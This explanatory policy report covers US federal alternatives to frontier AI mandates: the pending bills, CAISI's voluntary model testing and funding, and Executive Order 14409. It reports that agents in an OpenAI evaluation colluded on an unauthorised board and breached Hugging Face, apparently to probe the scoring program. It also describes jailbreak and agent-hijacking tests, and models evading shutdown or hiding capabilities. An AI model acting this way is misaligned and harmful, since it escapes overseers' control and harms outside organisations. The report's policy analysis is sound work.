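# Non-regulatory federal alternatives to frontier AI mandates

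## What is a non-regulatory alternative, and which mandates would it replace?

Non-regulatory alternatives to frontier AI mandates are measures the US federal government takes to reduce the risks of frontier AI without placing a legal duty on its developers. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that run on them. Its developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A mandate, or binding rule, is a duty on developers that Congress sets by statute or an agency sets by regulation, backed by penalties.

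Since 1993, *Executive Order 12866* has required US federal agencies that plan a rule to look for non-regulatory ways to achieve the same goal. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' rules for the President, publishes Circular A-4, the manual for comparing these alternatives with the planned rule.

### The duty to look for alternatives

Section 1(b)(3) of the order requires each agency to "identify and assess available alternatives to direct regulation". Its examples are economic incentives, such as user fees and marketable permits, and information that helps the public make their own choices. Section 1(b)(8) separately covers alternative forms of regulation, such as a rule that sets a performance target and lets the firm choose how to meet it. Considering a milder rule therefore does not by itself satisfy section 1(b)(3).

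The examples are an imperfect guide to AI policy, because a fee or permit scheme can itself impose a legal duty. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee to the Commerce Department. A developer that failed to do so would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. Under a marketable permit scheme, the government caps an activity and requires a permit for each unit of it. Firms may trade permits, which changes who cuts back, but acting without one is still illegal.

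Information about AI models can also reach the public with or without a mandate. The government can test a model with the developer's consent and publish the result, which places no legal obligation on the developer. A statute that requires the developer to publish is a mandate, even if the public learns much the same facts.

For frontier AI, a non-regulatory alternative is better defined more narrowly, as a government measure that places no legal duty on developers. A measure qualifies if a company can refuse it without breaking the law. A company that refuses may still lose a contract, a grant or some goodwill in Washington, and the government may be counting on that.

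Purchasing conditions are the non-regulatory alternative closest to regulation. A vendor that signs a federal contract must follow its terms, but no vendor has to sign. The executive order's exemption for military and foreign-affairs rules does not cover procurement regulations. If an agency wrote an AI purchasing condition into a general procurement regulation, it could therefore be subject to review under the order, even though the condition would bind only willing vendors.

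### The four options

In government testing, a developer gives federal evaluators access to a model, preferably before release, so they can measure its dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards. The main federal tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies to volunteer for benchmarking of cyber capabilities and to give access up to 30 days before wider release, according to *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

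Safety research funding pays scientists inside or outside government to find better ways of measuring, securing and controlling models. Purchasing conditions require developers to meet certain safety terms if they want to sell to the federal government. Voluntary standards describe good practice, and pledges record a company's promise to follow it, but companies decide whether to comply with either.

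### What Circular A-4 asks for

OMB (2003) wrote Circular A-4 to refine a "best practices" document from 1996, and put the draft through public comment, outside peer review and review by other agencies. Under the circular, the analyst states the problem and explains why private markets or existing law will not solve it. The analyst then sets a baseline, which is what would happen without the proposed action, and measures every option against it. In OMB's short primer, *Circular A-4, Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the later steps are to choose a time horizon, list a range of options, trace their consequences, put money values on benefits and costs where possible, discount future amounts, and describe both any effects that could not be valued and how uncertain the totals are. The result is an estimate of net benefits, which are benefits to society minus costs to society, whoever bears them.

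Listing the options is the most important step for AI, because many of them are beyond what any one agency can now do. The circular directs agencies to analyse such options anyway where they would best serve the order's principles. *Regulatory Alternatives*, a policy brief from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, explains that this analysis can inform the President and Congress even when the agency itself has little discretion. The brief also describes a precedent for comparing measures much like the four above. When the Energy Department proposed efficiency standards for pool heaters and water heaters in 2009, it considered eight alternatives, including voluntary efficiency targets, bulk government purchases, consumer rebates and tax credits.

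Agencies often do less than this. Mercatus scored the analyses behind 87 regulations from 2008 and 2009. Seven identified no alternatives, and 34, nearly 40 percent, contained nothing on which alternative would maximise net benefits. These figures are old and may not describe current practice. Mercatus suggests that agencies often settle on a rule first and analyse the alternatives afterwards, if at all. The same habit could spoil a comparison of AI policies.

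OMB replaced the 2003 circular on 9 November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision set the default social rate of time preference, a rate for discounting future benefits and costs, at 2 percent. It also recommended a global view of whose benefits and costs to count, and offered guidance on distributional weights, which give a dollar more or less value depending on who receives it. A low discount rate and a global scope would both tend to raise the measured value of preventing a worldwide catastrophe, so the choice of version matters for AI.

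The revision lasted little more than a year. In Executive Order 14192, the White House (2025) directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the text of 17 September 2003. The 2003 version applies again, and OMB appears not to have changed it since. The order also requires an agency to identify ten existing regulations for elimination when it proposes a new one. A testing programme or a research grant would probably not count as a new regulation, which gives agencies another reason to consider such measures first.

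### Why the comparison is only "A-4-style"

The executive order binds agencies when they take "regulatory action", meaning steps towards a final rule. The 1993 version exempted independent regulatory agencies from most of its requirements. The White House's *Executive Order 12866*, as amended in February 2025, covers those agencies, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, and keeps section 1(b)(3) word for word.

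Circular A-4 does not apply to Congress. Neither a bill nor an appropriation for a testing centre is an agency rule, so nobody has to prepare an A-4 analysis before legislators vote on either. Comparing the net benefits of a bill and a spending programme is therefore A-4-style analysis, which uses OMB's method voluntarily.

There is a good argument for borrowing it before Congress acts. If the FRONTIER Act became law, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and the executive order would ordinarily apply to them. But the statute would already require audits. Officials could compare a strict audit rule with a looser one, but they could not choose voluntary testing instead, because the order's preference for the highest net benefits does not apply where a statute requires another approach.

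### The harms at issue

The leading bills address harms from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Loss of control means a model pursues aims its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disabling the tools used to monitor it or shut it down.

The FRONTIER Act attaches numbers to these fears. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also follow one of three paths:

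- the model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The test covers only single incidents, so it also leaves out slow or scattered harms, such as job losses or many small frauds that add up to billions. The benefits of the alternatives have to be measured against the same list, or one side will get credit for preventing harms that the other was never meant to address.

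### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking database entry, lists it as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July 2026. Under the sponsors' text of 22 July, developers take on more duties as they grow. Its revenue and spending tests cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliated companies.

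| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
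| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

An auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, while a verification organisation, which would need a federal licence and independence from the AI industry, judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. To meet that standard, mitigation must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Under the bill, private verifiers would therefore do a cost-benefit analysis similar to the one OMB asks of agencies, with even less data.

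Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Breaching the reporting or audit duties carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

Commerce could also issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use once the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The penalty for defying an order rises to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations are crimes.

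According to the summary, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Its sponsors cite California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as the kind of statute they have in mind. Without new federal action, developers would therefore still face state mandates. Voluntary federal programmes would operate alongside these state laws, whereas the Act as introduced would largely move regulation in these areas from the states to the federal government.

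### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9917, has a much narrower aim and measures companies differently. Lieu's draft of 13 July, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would revisit both definitions every year.

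A covered company would have to keep the technical means to stop its system from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down altogether. It would have 15 days to report a covered incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include events that harm nobody, such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding a capability from a monitoring mechanism, if they occur outside structured testing.

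Lieu's office describes a power to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The draft allows this only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, and the response must be proportionate to the incident. The power is still partly preventive because covered incidents include warning signs that cause no harm, but a test result showing that a model could help build a weapon would not trigger it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders require only an imminent risk.

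A company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Ordinary violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The bill would also require Homeland Security to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

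The two bills could conflict. According to Trahan's summary, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Homeland Security could perhaps argue that its own orders have different grounds because they are based on a past incident, but if Congress wanted both laws, it would do better to resolve the question in the legislation.

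Much of what these bills require has a voluntary counterpart. Without any law requiring it, a developer can publish a safety framework, let outsiders test its models and report incidents, and a federal buyer can require a shutdown capability by contract. The emergency order has no such counterpart, because none of the four options lets an official make an unwilling company stop running a model.

### Where the bills stand after the 2026 elections

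Neither bill has become law. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. A mandate is now more likely, but in the Senate they are four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end a filibuster, and in both chambers they fall short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act and expected Lieu to keep pursuing his bill, but considered the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

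Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced, so the FRONTIER Act may return in a different form. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. If that text replaces H.R. 9925, the voluntary options will be alternatives to a more demanding federal mandate, and the stricter state laws will remain in force.

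## What happens when a developer lets the government test a model?

A voluntary test begins with an agreement between a developer and CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI's staff test the model, often with some of its safeguards switched off, and tell the developer what they found. The developer then decides whether to change anything.

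Executive Order 14409 set up a separate process for cyber capabilities, which security agencies lead.

### The agreement

CAISI signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when it was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They were memoranda of understanding that gave the institute access to new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). A memorandum of understanding normally records what each side intends to do, and neither side can usually enforce it in court, so a developer could probably go back on its promise to share models without breaking the law.

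On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the earlier partnerships, with Anthropic and OpenAI, were continuing, for a total of five participating developers.

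CAISI also signs cooperative research and development agreements, which are more formal contracts between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under one, it worked with the data company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale has held back the test data because models can learn the answers to a test that circulates widely.

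### What the testers can see

Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of a model that have reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST. If a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that request, but not whether the model could have planned the attack. Someone who stole the model's weights, or found wording that got past the refusal, might be able to use the model's full capability.

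Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they also run separate software that screens inputs and outputs. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the capabilities of that Chinese model with those of three US models whose screening software had been switched off. The US models still had their trained refusals, so their scores may understate what someone could do after removing both safeguards.

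CAISI also convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, whose experts from several agencies regularly give feedback on evaluations. Evaluators from those agencies can take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Both matter most for weapons, because a private tester may not know which facts are dangerous, and an official who does know may be unable to say so outside a secure facility.

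Other agencies also work with developers. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations by content, with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it already runs the classifier on Claude traffic to detect nuclear misuse, and that early data suggests it works well. Although this is a developer's assessment of its own safeguard, it shows that cooperation with the government can lead to a working product as well as a test score.

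The developer and the government agree on when testers get access and how deep it goes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) access at various stages of a model's development. The fullest public account of deep access covers OpenAI's work with UK AISI. From May 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its biological safeguards, model versions without certain guardrails, internal policy documents, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this access allowed the British team to find failures that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to reach. A government tester with only the public model would probably have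 missed some of them too.

### What the developer does with the results

The best-documented success of CAISI's joint testing is its work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped it learn how the system was built, and then attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. At first it thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a technique for misleading the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could, in some circumstances, have taken over a user's session. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day.

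UK AISI, working in parallel, produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds of testing. Near the end, UK AISI could still find attacks that worked across many requests, but developing them took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they finished.

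These results are good evidence that government testers can find serious problems that a well-funded company has missed. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because OpenAI chose which examples to publish. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led to security improvements at both companies, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details.

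The ChatGPT Agent case is also imperfect evidence for testing before release, because CAISI attacked the released product. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can be more valuable than one-off evaluations before deployment. Time to work on the product and quick access to the company's engineers may matter more than when testing starts.

OpenAI had a strong reason to fix these flaws because they threatened its customers. The voluntary approach would face a harder test if addressing a finding meant months of delay or withdrawing a profitable capability. NIST describes the agreements as a way to encourage "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI has no power to block a release. A developer can accept a finding, dispute it, or release the model unchanged. Even if the developer changes nothing, the government knows about the danger and can warn its agencies or prepare defences.

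### What CAISI's evaluations have found

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of leading models that developers had not released. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The total appears to include evaluations done after release, so it does not show how many models CAISI examined while the developer could still easily delay the launch.

CAISI's most detailed public findings are about Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. CAISI can test these models on its own servers without an agreement, but only after release.

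NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. The best US model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than the US models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task.

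The Commerce Secretary used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates", but CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation gives some reason to doubt that the center chooses its tests to flatter US companies. In 2025 CAISI found a US model that cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, the Chinese model was cheaper than the closest US competitor on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

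The V4 Pro evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields. Five of them show how much the choice of test matters:

| Benchmark | Task | Test material public? | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
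| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading US models, while CAISI estimated eight months. The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is 6 or 7 percentage points on the first two tests and more than 30 on the two non-public ones. One would expect this pattern if a developer had trained its model, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public questions. Such training cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap is also large on the public hacking puzzles. Still, a developer's own benchmark results are a weak substitute for an outside test with unseen questions.

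To combine scores from different tests, CAISI adapts item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who have sat different exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from all the results at once. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The single scale assumes that one number can describe a model's ability across very different tasks.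 A model could be average overall and unusually good at something dangerous, which is why CAISI calculates a separate cyber score.

That separate score was useful for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged the model similar in overall ability to a US model from December 2025, but similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software fault into a working attack, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available points, compared with 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

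GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI tested the US models with their outer layer of screening software on and the Chinese models without one, to match how people would use each. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to practical risk, but it does not show that US developers are better at training models to refuse. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can also remove its refusals.

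CAISI completed this 21-page assessment 22 days after Z.ai released the model. An evaluation of similar scope could therefore fit within a 30-day window before release if the developer gave CAISI access at the start and CAISI already had the tests. UK AISI's repeated testing and repair work with OpenAI took months, so it could not fit within that window.

### The separate cyber process under Executive Order 14409

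Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts three officials in charge of the cyber process: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the renamed centre the lead on unclassified evaluations.

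Section 3 of the order gave these officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting several other officials. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same person both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors.

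The officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, which get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

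The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still meet the order's terms. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order doesn't specify when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when the period ends. These details could decide whether the review works, since a tester with a few days' access to a nearly finished product can do little except confirm the developer's own results.

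The process covers a narrower set of dangers than CAISI does. Its benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. CAISI's remit lists biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones. It does not list loss of control, but the risks it lists are only examples.

The administration finalised the framework in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and have no plans to publish the details. It also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the most advanced products of US developers. The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret,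 because a developer could train a model to pass them and an adversary could learn what the government worries about. The case for keeping the time limits or the developer's options after an adverse finding secret is weaker.

Section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", so the process remains a non-regulatory alternative. But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves any powers that agencies already have under other laws.

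The government used one of those powers that same summer. De Mooy describes an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. She thinks developers probably cooperate with the review because resisting would be worse for them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That overstates its legal force, since neither the order nor the framework makes it unlawful to release a model without review, but it may describe how the choice feels to a developer that has seen a competitor's products shut down. If companies take part because they fear export controls, an analyst shouldn't attribute all of their participation to the voluntary framework or assume that the delays they accept are harmless.

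### The Hugging Face breach and internal use

Both processes focus mainly on models that are about to be released. A developer may use a model internally for weeks or months before then, and a serious accident can happen during that time.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack began in an internal OpenAI cyber evaluation with an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach four days earlier.

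METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

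OpenAI's existing agreement with CAISI did not prevent the breach. The framework under Executive Order 14409 was not yet final. Even if it had been, its access period is tied to when a developer plans to release a covered model to trusted partners, and the breach happened during internal testing. Evaluating the model alone might also have missed the danger, because the accident depended on OpenAI's test environment as well as the model's capabilities. To judge that risk, an evaluator would have to inspect the developer's network controls, its monitoring, and how it runs many agents together.

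Earlier government access could have helped, because a warning that the model was unusually good at breaking into systems might have led OpenAI to isolate it more strictly. The order lets developers approach the government about models under development, and Anthropic's account shows that CAISI can receive a model well before release. But the order doesn't require developers to seek such a warning before they start their own tests, and they may not know they need one until those tests are under way.

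OpenAI and Anthropic both reported agents hacking into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosure covered three organisations and misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Government testers face a similar hazard, because a cyber evaluation gives a capable model a reason to attack something and CAISI often works with versions whose safeguards the developer has reduced.

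A mandate would not necessarily close the gap either. The AI Kill Switch Act as introduced counts harmless warning signs only if they occur outside structured testing. The exclusion makes sense for a controlled experiment, because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour to study it. But the Hugging Face attack began in a structured test and then reached a real company. It could fall outside the bill unless it met the separate thresholds for deaths or economic damage, or unless officials decided the test had ended once the agents left their intended environment. Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays within the test environment.

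The FRONTIER Act comes closer to addressing the problem because its reporting duty and emergency orders cover internal use. However, a quarterly report could still arrive too late for a model that a company trained and started testing a few weeks earlier.

So far, the government has responded with voluntary measures. On 16 October 2026, three federal bodies, including CAISI, published ten practices for preventing and handling such incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They include strict limits on agents' network access and outside review of the controls. The practices apply at the right stage of a model's life, but developers can ignore them, just as they can ignore CAISI's findings.

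### Who takes part

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) identifies three possible gaps in the order's coverage. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. The paper also describes drawbacks that could discourage a developer. Officials may ask probing questions about the model's design and training data, and attackers could target the federal systems that hold these details.

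OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which do much of the most advanced AI development in the US, all have agreements with CAISI. Those agreements are separate from the order's framework, so signing one does not commit a company to the classified cyber review.

Counting companies also overstates coverage if a company submits only some of its models or submits them too late. Voluntary testing works only if developers submit their riskiest models early enough for testers to find problems and for developers to fix them. The five companies also do not include every major developer. Meta, for example, was not among those that NIST and Axios named in May 2026. One careless developer outside the programme could cause the catastrophe that the others had guarded against.

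Foreign developers are harder to reach. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 only after its weights were public and could no longer be recalled. CAISI estimated that the model had roughly the same cyber ability as a leading US model released four months earlier. Testing US models before release can still give defenders a few months to fix the weaknesses such models can find. Such testing cannot keep the capability out of circulation for long if foreign developers keep publishing their weights, and a US mandate would have much the same limit.

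## What would federal testing need to be competent and trusted?

CAISI gets access to a model through an agreement with its developer. To find out what is dangerous about the model, CAISI then needs specialist staff, computing power and, for weapons-related tests, secure facilities. Congress has to pay for most of this. People outside the government will rely on the results only if they can read them and have some assurance that neither the developer nor the White House shaped them. In 2026 CAISI had little money, lost two directors and stopped publishing its test reports.

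### What CAISI has to spend

The statement accompanying NIST's fiscal 2026 appropriation set aside "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in each of the two previous years. Meanwhile, the number of developers with CAISI agreements had grown from two to five.

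The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. That includes $5 million a year from a $10 million loan, which CAISI spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to agencies' technology. The remaining $10 million is the better guide to what CAISI can count on, because the loan covered only those two years.

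*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) also uses the $10 million figure and puts it at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. Including the loan narrows the ratio to a little over five to one.

The President asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding by $16 million in fiscal year 2027, from a base of $11 million to $27 million (NIST, *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million, probably because it counts an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million as part of the increase. CAISI's expansion is the only programme increase in a submission that would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, mostly by dropping one-off projects that Congress had added.

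Rep. Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead Republican sponsor, has a separate bill, H.R. 9363, that would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year in funding. He said at a House hearing in July that it needed closer to $100 million.

| Annual amount | What it represents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | CAISI's fiscal 2026 appropriation | Federal Budget IQ |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the loan | IFP |
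| $20 million | Funding in H.R. 9363 | FedScoop |
| $26 million | A "limited" CAISI that runs basic evaluations | IFP |
| $27 million | The President's request for fiscal 2027 | NIST |
| About $80 million | UK AI Security Institute, implied by the one-eighth ratio | ABC News |
| $84 million | An "equipped" CAISI that can do all its assigned work | IFP |
| $850 million | US spending if it matched the UK's share of total government spending | IFP |

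The last figure measures priority more than need. A larger country may have more at stake, but testing the same model there does not cost more.

### Staff, computing power and output

The requested $16 million would pay for 34 new posts, although NIST expects slow hiring to limit first-year staffing to the equivalent of 25 full-time employees. Just under a third of the money would go to pay and benefits, and much of the rest to research contracts, outside services and equipment. Most of the scientists and engineers would earn about $144,000 or $169,000.

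Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to serve "tours of duty". Short appointments would bring in people who know how developers build and test their latest models, but they would often have worked for a company CAISI tests, or hope to work for one later.

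Two of the 34 posts are for offensive cyber specialists. None has a biology title, even though the request cites biological threats as a reason for the money. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for these threats with the Homeland Security and Energy departments, which have relevant expertise. Working with them is cheaper than building a second team, but it makes CAISI's schedule depend on other agencies' priorities.

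IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, CAISI's appropriation would cover 28 people, with almost nothing left for computing, and the British institute's budget would cover more than 220. These figures illustrate purchasing power and are not actual headcounts.

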